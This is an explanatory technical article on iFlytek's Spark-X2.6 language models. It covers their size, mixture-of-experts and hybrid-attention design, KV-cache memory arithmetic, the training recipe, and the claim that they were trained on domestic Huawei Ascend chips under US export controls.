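# iFlytek's Spark-X2.6: a 293-billion-parameter model built on Chinese chips

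## The release of October 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

Spark-X2.6 is a family of large language models from iFlytek, a Chinese company that started in speech recognition. It consists of a large cloud model, which runs in data centres, and a small device model, which runs on a user's own phone, PC, car or robot. Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek's chairman, presented both in Beijing on 22 October 2026 and said the company had trained them entirely on Chinese computing hardware.

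The release took place at iFlytek's yearly developer festival, the tenth according to 界面's *要“用得起”也要“用得好”，科大讯飞为行业重算AI“成本账* (2026), with exhibitions in Beijing and in the company's home city, Hefei. Liu's other announcements included a speech model called SparkAudio 1.0, technology for talking to robots, a platform of "digital employees" for companies and a line of PCs that run AI locally, as listed in 澎湃新闻's *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *科大讯飞，要从“端侧”突围 科大讯飞的“新路线* (2026) reported that Liu spent little of the Spark-X2.6 part of the keynote on the cloud model and dwelt on the device model. Liu's stated aim is for 60% of work to run on the device alone, 30% on device and cloud together, and 10% in the cloud alone.

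The headline figures are for the cloud model, which has 293 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active for any one token, and can take in 1 million tokens at once. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing* (2026) reports that the model already runs on a cluster of 10,000 Chinese accelerator cards. iFlytek says it made training on very long inputs about 4 times as efficient and running the finished model 4.5 times as efficient.

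Two claims drew most of the attention. One concerns domestic compute, meaning chips, servers and software from Chinese suppliers. According to 澎湃新闻, Liu argues that a company controls its own technology only if it can train a competitive model on Chinese chips, not just run one on them. US export restrictions make that argument more pressing, and iFlytek is using it to sell abroad. In an interview for China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026), Liu offered the combination of homegrown models and domestic computing power as a "second option" for the world's AI developers. On the day of the launch, 吕's *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6，端侧4B小模型本地处理敏感信息* (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed which chip it used for training.

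The release has also been described as open source, but only the small device model appears to be available for download. Global Times wrote that iFlytek had "released and open-sourced" Spark-X2.6, then described the 293-billion-parameter model. 赵 (2026), in *讯飞刘庆峰：敏感数据留在端，复杂任务交给云*, reported for China Science Daily that iFlytek offers the device model as a download and the cloud model through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to a model on the company's servers. In late October, the company's download page, XHToken's *Spark-X2.6*, listed six entries, all versions of the small model.

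### iFlytek and the Spark series

iFlytek dates from 1999 and has its headquarters in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, according to TMTPost's *iChina's Flytek Launches Spark X2 Large Model Based on Domestic Computing Power*. Speech technology led it into translation devices, recorders and office notebooks, and from there into whole sectors. Education is a main market. iFlytek's homework-grading machines are in more than 3,000 schools, by the company figures in 华龙网's *从科大讯飞“1024”开发者节 看全国产AI的技术跃迁和落地实践* (2026), and it sells tablets that tutor children at home. In healthcare it runs a medical-imaging service that covers areas with 260 million people. Its legal assistant helps with reviewing evidence, planning litigation and checking contracts, and Global Times lists state-owned enterprises and judicial services among the places where Liu says the new model does well. Schools, hospitals and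 courts all hold records that they are reluctant to send to someone else's data centre, which goes some way to explaining why a company with these customers would put a small local model at the centre of its keynote.

In June 2026 Liu announced a wholly owned subsidiary for the Spark models, 词元星火 (literally "token spark"), with registered capital of 1 billion yuan. Its head is Liu Quan, whom 每日经济新闻 describes as the most important developer of the models. On Hugging Face, the main international site for downloading models, the account is named XHToken and the team SparkLLM, so the models are not listed under iFlytek or 词元星火.

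iFlytek brought out its first Spark model in 2023. Spark X1 followed in 2025 and was already in the company's tutoring tablets by the time of China Innovation Watch's *iFlytek’s AI tutor doubled revenue in six months* (2025), that September. X1.5, the subject of Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils "Spark X1.5" Deep Reasoning Model*, came out later the same year, and X2 in February 2026. The X2.5 generation arrived in two parts. On 1 September 2026 the subsidiary released two device models, X2.5-4B and X2.5-1.7B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. On 7 September iFlytek released the X2.5 cloud model, which 每日经济新闻's *讯飞星火X2.5正式发布，基于全国产算力完成全流程训练及推理* (2026) lists at 293 billion parameters with 30 billion active. X2.6 came 45 days later, with a cloud model of exactly the same size.

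iFlytek says that training X2.6 took two to three months, so given that short interval, the work must have begun before X2.5 was released. Because the two models are the same size, X2.6 could plausibly be X2.5 with further training rather than a new model trained from scratch, though this is not confirmed in the launch reports.

Only part of iFlytek's domestic-compute claim was new in October. The company had said in February that it trained X2 entirely on domestic compute, and it said the same of X2.5 in September. In October it claimed for the first time a breakthrough in coding and agent work on such hardware. In this work, a model takes many steps and its input keeps growing, which strains chips with little memory. Explaining why requires a few technical terms.

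### The terms, followed through one coding task

Suppose a programmer has a code repository, a folder of program files, with about 20,000 lines of code, and one of its automatic tests is failing. The programmer asks a language model to find and fix the fault.

Before the model processes the files, software cuts the text into **tokens**, each about a word or part of one. At about ten tokens to a line (an assumed figure, like the others in this example), the repository comes to 200,000 tokens. The model can consider them all together only if they fit in its **context window**, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. A window of 1 million tokens would hold this repository with ample room to spare, but with a window of 128,000 the programmer would have to feed it in by pieces. *端侧首个支持百万上下文的模型，宣布开源* (赵, 2026) reports that when users of earlier on-device models split a long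 document and asked about each part separately, the model lost track of what had come before.

A model predicts the next token from the preceding ones using its **parameters**, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. In a conventional ("dense") network, every parameter is used to process every token. The Spark cloud model is a **mixture of experts**, or MoE. Parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small selector picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are the **active parameters**. The label 293B-A30B means that the model has 293 billion parameters in total, of which 30 billion, or about a tenth, are active. Each token therefore requires roughly as much arithmetic as in a dense 30-billion-parameter model, but all 293 billion parameters must stay in memory because any expert may be needed for the next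 token.

Running a trained model is called inference, and it has two phases. In **prefill**, the model processes its input, here the repository and the programmer's request. All the input tokens are known in advance, so the chips can process many of them in parallel, and speed depends mostly on how fast the chips do arithmetic. In **decoding**, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chips must repeatedly fetch the active parameters from memory while doing comparatively little arithmetic. Speed in this phase depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to processor. iFlytek says it had to work around both limited memory and limited bandwidth on Chinese chips.

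Memory has to hold the **KV cache** as well as the parameters. When the model processes a token, its attention layers (the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another) compute two sets of numbers for it, a key and a value. The model compares later tokens with the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant, and uses information from the matching values. Keys and values for earlier text do not change as new text follows, so the system stores them in the cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows with the context and takes up a lot of memory at hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model card for the earlier device model, XHToken's *Spark-X2.5-4B*, describes the balance between performance, speed and cache use as a long-standing bottleneck in agent work.

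An **agent** is a model that carries out a task in steps, calling tools and reacting to the results. An ordinary program, often called a harness, executes the tool calls. In the example, the model issues a call to run the failing test, the harness runs it and adds the error message to the context, the model issues a call to open a file, and so on until the test passes. A **long task** is one like this, with many steps and a growing context.

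Suppose the repair takes 40 steps, and each adds 2,500 tokens of commands, results and notes to the agent's initial 200,000. Without a cache, the system would have to process the whole context again at every step, for a total of 9.95 million input tokens. Keeping the full cache would reduce the total to 297,500, because the system would process each token only once. The **cache hit rate** is the share of input tokens whose stored results the system can reuse, which is 97% in this example. iFlytek says the rate for its own service has risen from 63% to 95.7%, according to 华龙网.

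If the repository were confidential, the programmer might prefer to keep it on the premises. One way to do that is to run a model there with **open weights**, trained parameters that anyone may download. For example, when the subsidiary released the X2.5 device models in September, it published the weights, a code repository and deployment instructions, as 赵 reported. That list did not include the roughly 20 trillion tokens of text used to train them. This is the usual arrangement. People often call such models open source, although outsiders can run and modify them but not reproduce them. Chinese developers have a particular reason to release weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* relays the argument, made about another Chinese company, Moonshot, that a developer short of hardware can still spread its model widely if others host it.

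Software can also choose between the programmer's own machine and iFlytek's servers. **Device-cloud routing** means deciding whether a task runs on the device, in the cloud or on both. Expert selection is a different process, though it is sometimes called routing too. An expert selector works inside one network and chooses again for every token, while device-cloud routing assigns tasks or parts of tasks to separate models.

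### What iFlytek has published

The public record on the cloud model consists mainly of Liu's keynote, press reports about it and a price page on iFlytek's website. The company's English press release of 26 October, Media OutReach Newswire's *iFLYTEK Unveils Spark-X2.6 and a Range of New Products* (2026), does not give the model's size, identify the hardware or mention open source. As of early December 2026, iFlytek appears to have issued no technical report or model card (the descriptive page that normally accompanies a download) for the cloud model.

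The press reports are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. A sentence saying that a model for business use must handle complex tasks while guarding data and lowering costs appears in China Science Daily as a quotation from Liu and, almost word for word, in 澎湃新闻 as the outlet's own prose. Both outlets probably worked from the same company text, so when several print the same efficiency figure, it is safest to count it as a single claim by iFlytek. 吕's report is more useful than most because it compares the price page with the one for X2.5 and notes where the company gave no details. For instance, iFlytek said that the share of tasks the device model can complete alone had risen from 12.8% to over 40%, but did not explain how it had counted.

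The device model is better documented. Its Hugging Face page, SparkLLM's *Spark-X2.6-4B*, offers the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. On GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site where it also keeps the documentation for SparkLLM's *Spark-X2.5* (2026), the team states that X2.6-4B has exactly the same architecture as X2.5-4B. It attributes the gains to better post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and use tools. The X2.5-4B model card, which covers the attention design, the training stages and the use of Huawei's Ascend chips, therefore also describes the new device model's architecture. It does not describe the cloud model, since it covers only the two small models and does not mention a mixture of experts.

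## The models: size, attention design and training recipe

The few published figures for the Spark-X2.6 cloud model are enough to calculate how much computation and memory its parameters require. Outside developers have inspected the small device model in more detail, including the dimensions of its matrices. Those dimensions also make it possible to calculate how much memory a long text takes up, and therefore which devices can hold a million tokens.

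### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A large language model is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. A feed-forward network, a simpler block of multiplications, then processes each token by itself. In a mixture of experts, a layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and the selector chooses which of them process each token.

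By the time a token reaches the selector, it has become a list of numbers, x. The selector multiplies x by a small matrix, which gives one score for each expert. It keeps the k highest scores, drops the rest and rescales the ones it kept into shares g that add up to 1. Only the matching experts E process x, and the layer adds their outputs in proportion to the shares:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)

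If k is 2 and the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, the result is 0.7 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts; training adjusts the selector and the experts together. Developers usually include a way to encourage an even spread of tokens, because otherwise a few experts can receive most of them while the rest learn almost nothing.

The attention matrices, the selectors and the table that turns tokens into numbers lie outside the experts and are used for every token. For each token, the cloud model's 30 billion active parameters therefore consist of these shared parameters plus the chosen experts, and the other 263 billion belong to experts that were not chosen. The label 293B-A30B is not enough to work out how the 30 billion divide. A model with about 12.5 billion shared parameters that uses 8 of 128 experts would fit the label, and so would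 one with about 21.5 billion that uses 8 of 256.

### What 293B-A30B costs to run

Each active parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. With 30 billion active parameters, the model performs about 60 billion operations per token, compared with 586 billion for a dense model of the same total size. These figures exclude the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which take little compute for a short text and a great deal for a long one.

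All 293 billion parameters must still be held in memory. They take up 586 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, or 293 GB at 8 bits. If we assume accelerators with 64 GB of memory each, the weights alone would need ten of them at 16 bits or five at 8 bits, with little room left for the KV cache. iFlytek has not said which precision it uses to serve the model.

The effect on memory bandwidth depends on how many users the system serves at once. To produce one token for one user, the chips must read the 30 billion active parameters, or 60 GB at 16 bits. With many users, the tokens in a batch go to different experts. If every token used a random tenth of the experts, a batch of 32 tokens would use about 97% of them, and the chips would have to read nearly the whole model at each step. Each expert would process about three tokens each time it was read, so the amount of data read per token still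 falls as the batch grows, but more slowly than in a dense model with 30 billion parameters. A mixture of experts therefore suits an operator short of computing power, but its benefit is less obvious when memory is the constraint.

### The same size with a longer window

iFlytek has kept to this size for some time. X2.5 shared it, and X1.5, which the company presented at the previous year's developer festival according to Pandaily, appears to have had the same dimensions. The context window did change. It was 256,000 tokens in X2.5, as IT之家's *科大讯飞星火X2.5模型发布* (2026) reported on the day of that launch, and it is 1 million in X2.6.

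A context window can grow without adding parameters, because attention applies the same matrices to every token. The developer does need to train the model on long inputs and have enough memory for both training and serving. Keeping the size fixed would also have let iFlytek's engineers start from existing weights and keep their way of splitting the model across chips. That would be a sensible reason for keeping it fixed, though the company has not given it as its reason.

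When the X2.5 generation came out in September, both device models could take in 1 million tokens, while the cloud model could take in only a quarter of that. The cloud model caught up about six weeks later. The device models may have been first simply because training on long inputs takes much less compute with a small model.

For the cloud model, iFlytek has not disclosed:

- the number of layers, or the number of experts in each
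- how many experts the selector picks, and whether some of them process every token
- the type of attention and the number of key-value heads
- the amount of text used in training.

### The device models

Launch reports differ on the number of device models. 界面 lists two, X2.6-4B and X2.6-1.7B, while 澎湃新闻 mentions only the 4B. SparkLLM's GitCode page lists repositories for X2.6-4B and both X2.5 models but none for an X2.6-1.7B, so the 4B is the only X2.6 model outsiders can examine. The smaller model may exist inside iFlytek's products or be due for release later.

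界面 reported that Liu called 4 billion parameters a "threshold size" for direct use in robots, driving systems and AI PCs. Liu also presented X2.6-4B as the industry's first on-device model with a context of 1 million tokens. But seven weeks earlier, 快科技's *科大讯飞星火X2.5-4B、1.7B开源* (2026) had relayed the same claim from iFlytek about the X2.5 pair, so by the company's own account the predecessor was first.

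X2.6-4B has the same architecture as X2.5-4B, so the dimensions that developers published when they converted X2.5-4B to run in other software also apply to the newer model. Myric's *Spark-X2.5-4B-GGUF* gives 36 layers, a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, and 2,560 numbers to represent each token between layers. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. There are 16 query heads and 4 key-value heads per layer, and each head works with 256 numbers. Two other conversions, litert-community's *Spark-X2.5-4B* for Google's on-device software and nicolasembleton's *Spark-X2.5-4B-onnx* for web browsers, give the same attention settings.

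These dimensions can be checked against a published parameter count. Each layer has 26.3 million parameters in its attention matrices and 78.6 million in its feed-forward network, so the 36 layers hold 3.776 billion. The vocabulary table adds 0.336 billion, for a total of 4.112 billion. This matches the figure in OsaurusAI's *Spark-X2.5-4B-JANG_6M*, a version for Apple computers. A wrong number of heads or layers would have changed the total.

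The device model is dense, so it uses all 4.1 billion parameters for every token, which takes about 8 billion operations. The cloud model has 71 times as many parameters but needs only about seven times as much arithmetic per token.

### Three short-range layers for every long-range one

In ordinary **full attention**, each new token has a query, a list of numbers that represents what is relevant to it. The model compares this query with the stored keys of all earlier tokens, so the number of comparisons and the size of the cache both grow with the length of the text.

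**Sliding-window attention** limits the comparison to the most recent tokens, the last 512 in this model. Once the text is longer than that, a sliding layer can discard the oldest key and value whenever it stores a new one, so its cache stops growing. The drawback is that the layer cannot directly access earlier tokens.

XHToken combines the two in what the developers call a hybrid attention architecture, with one full-attention layer for every three sliding-window layers. The 36-layer model has 27 sliding layers and 9 full ones, always arranged as three sliding layers followed by one full layer. The sliding layers handle local context, such as grammar and the previous line of code. Three in a row can relay information across about 1,500 tokens at most, so anything more distant, such as a definition 300,000 tokens earlier, has to come through one of the full layers.

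The two kinds of layer also handle word order differently. The model marks each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key through an angle that grows with the position, so how well two tokens match depends partly on the distance between them. According to Myric, the sliding layers rotate all 256 numbers in a head, at speeds suited to short distances. The full layers rotate only 64 of the 256, and much more slowly. From the settings Myric gives, the slowest pair in a full layer would need about 19 million tokens for one complete turn, so its angle is different for every distance within a million-token window. The other 192 numbers carry no information about position and are matched on content alone. Myric warns that software applying one scheme to every layer would load the model without an error and produce fluent, wrong text.

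Each attention head also has a gate that multiplies its output by a number between 0 and 1, so the model can reduce a head's output when it isn't useful. The gates add only 40,960 parameters per layer.

### How much memory a million tokens takes

The size of the KV cache follows from a short formula:

cache size = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value. At 16 bits, one layer of X2.5-4B takes 2 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 4,096 bytes, or 4 KiB, per token. If all 36 layers used full attention, that would be 144 KiB per token, and a window of 1,048,576 tokens (the exact size of the "million") would need 144 GiB. In the hybrid, only the caches of the nine full-attention layers grow with the text. They take 36 KiB per token, or 36 GiB for the full window. The 27 sliding layers add only a fixed 54 MiB.

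Four query heads share each key-value head, a common arrangement called grouped-query attention. If each of the 16 query heads had its own key-value head, the key-value cache for a full context window would take up 576 GiB. Grouping reduces that to 144 GiB, and the hybrid design's sliding windows reduce it further to 36 GiB.

The same formula gives 14 KiB per token for the smaller device model. The specification page *Spark X2.5 1.7B* lists 28 layers, a quarter of them with full attention, and 2 key-value heads of size 256.

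| Tokens in context | 4B, if all layers had full attention | 4B, hybrid | 1.7B, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 4.5 GiB | 1.1 GiB | 0.4 GiB |
| 131,072 | 18 GiB | 4.5 GiB | 1.75 GiB |
| 262,144 | 36 GiB | 9 GiB | 3.5 GiB |
| 1,048,576 | 144 GiB | 36 GiB | 14 GiB |

A tester on the model's Hugging Face forum measured the difference on an ordinary Linux machine with 15 GiB of memory and no graphics card. The tester's post, *HER Hack-Astron #5*, reports peak memory use at 32,768 tokens as 3.73 GiB with the hybrid cache and 7.03 GiB with a full-length cache in every layer. The gap of 3.30 GiB is close to the 3.32 GiB the formula predicts, but the agreement may be partly luck. Going from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens with the hybrid cache raised the reading by only 0.16 GiB, where the formula predicts 0.84, and the tester notes that the readings are unstable because they include pages of the model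 file. The last trial, with a full-length cache for 131,072 tokens, was clearer, because the model never finished loading and the operating system killed other programs to free memory.

### What "a million tokens on a device" amounts to

Filling the 4B model's context window takes about 44 GiB of memory, 36 for the cache and 7.7 for the weights at 16 bits. Compressing the weights to about 4 bits, as people usually do on small machines, reduces them to 2.4 GiB but doesn't shrink the cache. Storing the cache at 8 bits would halve it to 18 GiB, but might reduce accuracy. A well-equipped workstation or a PC with 64 GB of memory can run such a session, but a phone or a typical laptop cannot. XHToken notes in its instructions that the million-token setting "requires sufficient device memory" and advises users to reduce it when necessary.

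Versions packaged for consumer hardware have much lower context limits. The litert-community version, which its makers tested on an iPhone 17 Pro, is limited to 4,096 tokens, and they say the original's 1M context "does not apply on-device". OsaurusAI sets a limit of 131,072 tokens for Apple computers.

Speed is a second limit. Myric tested the model, compressed to between 5 and 6 bits, on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine unrelated to iFlytek's Spark models. It produced 48 tokens per second, and Myric found that memory bandwidth, about 123 GB per second, limited the speed. With a full context window, the machine would have to read the 36 GiB cache as well as the weights for every new token, which would cut output to about 3 tokens per second at the same bandwidth.

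Reading the input would be slow too. To process the last token of a full window, each full-attention layer performs about 17 billion operations to compare it with all the others. The nine layers together need about 155 billion, compared with 8 billion for all the model's parameters. Reading a million tokens on that desktop would take around 40 minutes at the rate of arithmetic implied by Myric's measurements, or closer to two and a half hours if all 36 layers used full attention. These are rough estimates, since real software does not run attention and ordinary multiplications at equal efficiency.

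Whether the model makes good use of so much text is a separate question. In *Spark-X2.5-4B-GGUF*, Mintche hid a password at three depths in a prompt of 14,997 tokens, and five versions of the model found it every time. That prompt fills 1.4% of the window, and Mintche calls the result only a functional check that does not validate the maximum-context claim. Myric likewise stresses that the memory figures do not measure retrieval.

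The hybrid design helps most at the lengths people will actually use on their own machines. At 131,072 tokens, enough for a long book or a moderate code repository, the cache takes 4.5 GiB instead of 18 GiB, so it fits on a mid-range PC that could not hold the larger one. 快科技 described a typical use in which a customer loads a complete after-sales manual and asks whether a device qualifies for an exchange if it failed after ten days and had third-party supplies in it. The answer depends on the chapters on returns, faults and exceptions together, and a manual like that is far shorter than a million tokens.

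### Whether the cloud model works the same way

iFlytek has published nothing showing that the cloud model uses hybrid attention, but the idea is plausible because the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi uses a very similar design at nearly the same scale in MiMo-V2-Flash. PaperAgent's *Inside Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash* describes that model as a mixture of experts with 309 billion parameters and hybrid sliding-window attention. Its successor, described in Xiaomi MiMo's *MiMo-V2.5*, has five sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer and a window of 128 tokens. A sixth of its layers therefore keep a growing cache, compared with a quarter in Spark's device models.

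iFlytek could also have stored keys and values in compressed form or had the model attend only to a selected subset of earlier tokens, as some other developers do. The choice matters for a service that offers a million-token window. Suppose the cloud model has 60 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, all of which are assumed figures. With full attention in every layer, one user's full window would take up 240 GiB, nearly as much as the entire model at 8 bits. With full attention in one layer out of four, it would take up 60 GiB. Without the real dimensions, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the model's efficiency comes from its architecture and how much from storage techniques.

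### The training recipe

The fullest account of how iFlytek trains a Spark model is the one XHToken gives for the X2.5 device models. It has five stages.

**Pretraining** came first, on about 20 trillion tokens from web pages, books, academic publications, code and encyclopedias. The team says it studied the data mixture extensively to decide how much weight to give mathematics, logic and code. For the 4B model, 20 trillion tokens is nearly 4,900 per parameter. A larger network trained on less text would perform better for the same training compute, but a small network takes less compute to run, which matters more on a phone or a robot.

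This stage took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token (two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections). If iFlytek used as much text for the cloud model, which is only a guess, the same stage would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, given that model's 30 billion active parameters.

A separate **long-context stage** followed, with sequences of up to 1 million tokens. It used hundreds of billions of tokens, at most a few per cent of the pretraining total. 快科技 reported that the material included long documents and technical literature. Developers commonly leave this stage until late because attention takes much more compute on long sequences. At 8,000 tokens, the comparisons in the 4B model's full layers add about 15% to the arithmetic for the last token of a sequence, while at a million they multiply it almost twentyfold. It takes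 much less compute to teach the language on short texts and then use a smaller amount of long text to teach the model to use distant context.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, the team trained the model on a curated set of example requests and answers. The base model could only continue a text, and this stage taught it to follow instructions, give output in a required structure and finish a task. It also provided a stable starting point for later training.

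**Reinforcement learning** trains the model on scores instead of examples. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, each attempt is scored, and training makes the better ones more likely. In programming, for example, the score can come from running the code against tests. The team did this for language understanding, reasoning, programming, agent work with tools, and instruction following. This produced a set of specialist models, which the team calls teachers.

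The last stage merged the specialists into one model using a method XHToken calls **MOPD**. XHToken doesn't expand the acronym, but it almost certainly stands for multi-teacher on-policy distillation, Xiaomi's name for a method it introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash. According to PaperAgent, Xiaomi's method dramatically reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. In the simplest version the student imitates texts that the teacher has written. The trouble is that the student sees only the teacher's good path. When it later makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation that the training never covered. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer, and the teacher for that subject evaluates every token of it. A common form of the signal for each token is:

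log(probability the teacher gives the token) − log(probability the student gives it)

Suppose the student is halfway through a proof and writes a token that it had given a probability of 0.6. If the teacher gives that token 0.9, the signal is +0.41 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.79 and training makes it less likely. The student thus gets feedback on its own mistakes at the point where it makes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning often provides a single score for an answer thousands of tokens long, which doesn't show which tokens caused the errors.

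Using several teachers solves a different problem, which is that further training in one skill tends to erode others. A single model that went through reinforcement learning for coding and then for conversation might lose some of its coding ability. With MOPD, each teacher can specialize fully in its own subject, and the student learns coding from one and conversation from another in the same run. XHToken does not give the size of the teachers, but they were developed from the fine-tuned model, so they were probably copies of the small model and not the 293-billion-parameter one.

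The later training stages must have changed for X2.6-4B. SparkLLM says better post-training improved the model's coding, agent work, long-context handling, multilingual use and reasoning, and iFlytek says it now trains the device and cloud models jointly. The team has not disclosed which stages it changed, or whether it started from the pretrained X2.5 weights or the finished model.

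## The Chinese chips and what "fully domestic" covers

iFlytek trains on Chinese chips mainly because it cannot rely on buying American ones. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence. The department added 28 Chinese organisations that month, citing their part in the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. From then on, a supplier needed a licence to sell iFlytek a chip that most other Chinese companies could simply order.

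The other companies lost that advantage in October 2022, when the US restricted sales to China of chips above a set performance level, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. A year later it extended the rule to the slower versions Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI accelerators. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. Because iFlytek is on the Entity List, it would still need its own licence, so this change helps its competitors more.

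### From the Entity List to X2.6

Huawei was the obvious partner because it designs the Ascend AI chips and also faces US restrictions. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, US rules in 2020 stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making the first Ascend chip, the 910. Huawei then needed at least two years to redesign it as the 910B, which could be produced in mainland China. CSET lists iFlytek among the 910B's buyers.

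In October 2023 iFlytek and Huawei presented a joint computing platform, Feixing ("flying star"). *国产大模型加速走进教育一线* (梁丹, 2026) describes it as the platform behind X2.6 and China's first domestic computing base with 10,000 accelerator cards.

Having the cards was not enough, because most training methods are written for Nvidia hardware. 唐辰同学 (2026), in the column *刘庆峰交出科大讯飞半张AI答卷*, puts the resulting delay at three to six months for each new mainstream algorithm. 界面 quotes Liu as saying that a major model used to take iFlytek a year when others needed three months.

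The company has given efficiency figures that are hard to interpret. When X1.5 came out in November 2025, Pandaily reported that its "reasoning efficiency" had risen from 25% to 84%. The column 唐辰同学 gives the same 84% with a starting point of 30%, and describes it as the efficiency of reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, which makes more sense. It adds a second figure, a rise from 30% to 93%, for the whole process of training a mixture-of-experts model. The column says Liu disclosed both figures at the October 2026 keynote, but the 84% had already been reported for X1.5, so it cannot be a result of the work on X2.6.

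Neither source gives the baseline. The figures are very unlikely to be percentages of the chips' theoretical maximum, since Huawei's engineers reported reaching only about 30% of it when they trained a large mixture-of-experts model on Ascend chips in 2025. iFlytek is probably comparing its cluster with an Nvidia cluster of similar size. If so, reaching 93% of an A100 system would be a much smaller achievement than reaching 93% of an H200 system.

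With X2.6, iFlytek made its next efficiency claim, that training on very long inputs is now about four times as fast. According to 唐辰同学, Liu conceded to investors on 29 April 2026 that training on very long inputs was a real limitation, said that iFlytek was working closely with Huawei teams on it, and promised results in October.

### What the chips can do

Published specifications show why long inputs were the main obstacle. The figures below for the 910B come from CSET, those for the 910C from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and those for the two versions of the 950 from Lockwood's reference page on Ascend, which takes them from a Huawei white paper. The H200 figures are Nvidia's. Where Huawei sells several versions of a chip, the table gives the fastest.

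| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 400 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 780 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 486 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 547 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |

These figures are all theoretical maximums. CSET also found that about 20 trillion of the 910B's 400 trillion operations come from a change in what Huawei counts.

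The H200 has about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of a 910B, 2.2 times the memory and 3 times the bandwidth. An operator can make up for that with more chips when conversations are short, but long contexts are harder. In a rough calculation for the cloud model, the weights take 586 GB at 16 bits, too much for a typical server of eight 910B chips, which has 512 GB of memory. At 8 bits they take 293 GB, which leaves 219 GB for everything else. If the KV cache for one full window of a million tokens takes 64 GB (an assumed figure, since iFlytek has not published the model's dimensions), that server can hold at most three such windows, while eight H200s could hold thirteen.

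Memory bandwidth determines how fast the model generates its answer. For each new token, the server has to read about 30 GB of active weights at 8 bits and, when the context window is full, the 64 GB cache as well. This would take at least 7.3 milliseconds on the eight 910Bs and 2.4 on the eight H200s. With a nearly empty window, the 910Bs would need only 2.3 milliseconds, so with a full one they spend most of the time reading the cache. The 910B's disadvantage is somewhat smaller in arithmetic speed, which matters more while the model is processing its input. Memory capacity is the hardest limit of the three, because a context that does not fit cannot run unless the operator adds chips or moves part of the cache elsewhere.

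The 910C puts two processor dies in one package, doubling every figure for the 910B. This means fewer servers are needed, but the balance between arithmetic and memory stays almost unchanged.

The research group Epoch AI notes in its study of Huawei's roadmap that Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. The 950 is therefore slower than the 910C at 16-bit precision. Its strength is in shorter number formats, with about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, roughly half the rate of Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

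Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions because fast memory is scarce. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for prefill, while the 950DT has the fast memory that decoding needs. The 950DT comes close to Nvidia's H200 in memory capacity and bandwidth, which makes it the first Ascend chip that looks well suited to long contexts.

### Which chip trained X2.6

iFlytek said at the same investor meeting in April that it planned to release a flagship model on the Ascend 950 platform in October. The flagship arrived on time, but, as 吕 noted on the day, the company did not name the chip, so nobody outside can confirm that it used the 950. The silence may have begun earlier. In August iFlytek's president, Wu Xiaoru, repeated the October promise, and 第一财经's *科大讯飞将于今年全球1024开发者节推出全新主力通用大模型* (2026) has Wu speaking of fully domestic compute without mentioning a model of chip.

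Most of the evidence points to Huawei but not to a particular chip. 梁丹 ties X2.6 to Feixing, which uses Ascend. SparkLLM states on the X2.5-4B model card that the team trained the small models on "Huawei Ascend clusters", and X2.6-4B shares their architecture. The card also includes instructions for running the model on three generations of Ascend hardware, including the 950DT. The team therefore had software for the new chip by September, but running a 4-billion-parameter model on a chip is much less demanding than training a 293-billion-parameter one on it.

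Most of the training is unlikely to have run on the 950, given the timing. iFlytek says that training took two to three months (界面 reports that Liu said two to three training runs instead), so it probably began in July or August. Epoch AI expects mass production of the 950DT to start in the second half of 2026, with the chip due in the fourth quarter, and Huawei scheduled its large 950DT systems for the same quarter. The 950PR had been in production since early in the year, but it has half the bandwidth of the 910C and would be an odd choice for training on long inputs. iFlytek would also have had to move to 8-bit arithmetic to benefit from switching to either chip.

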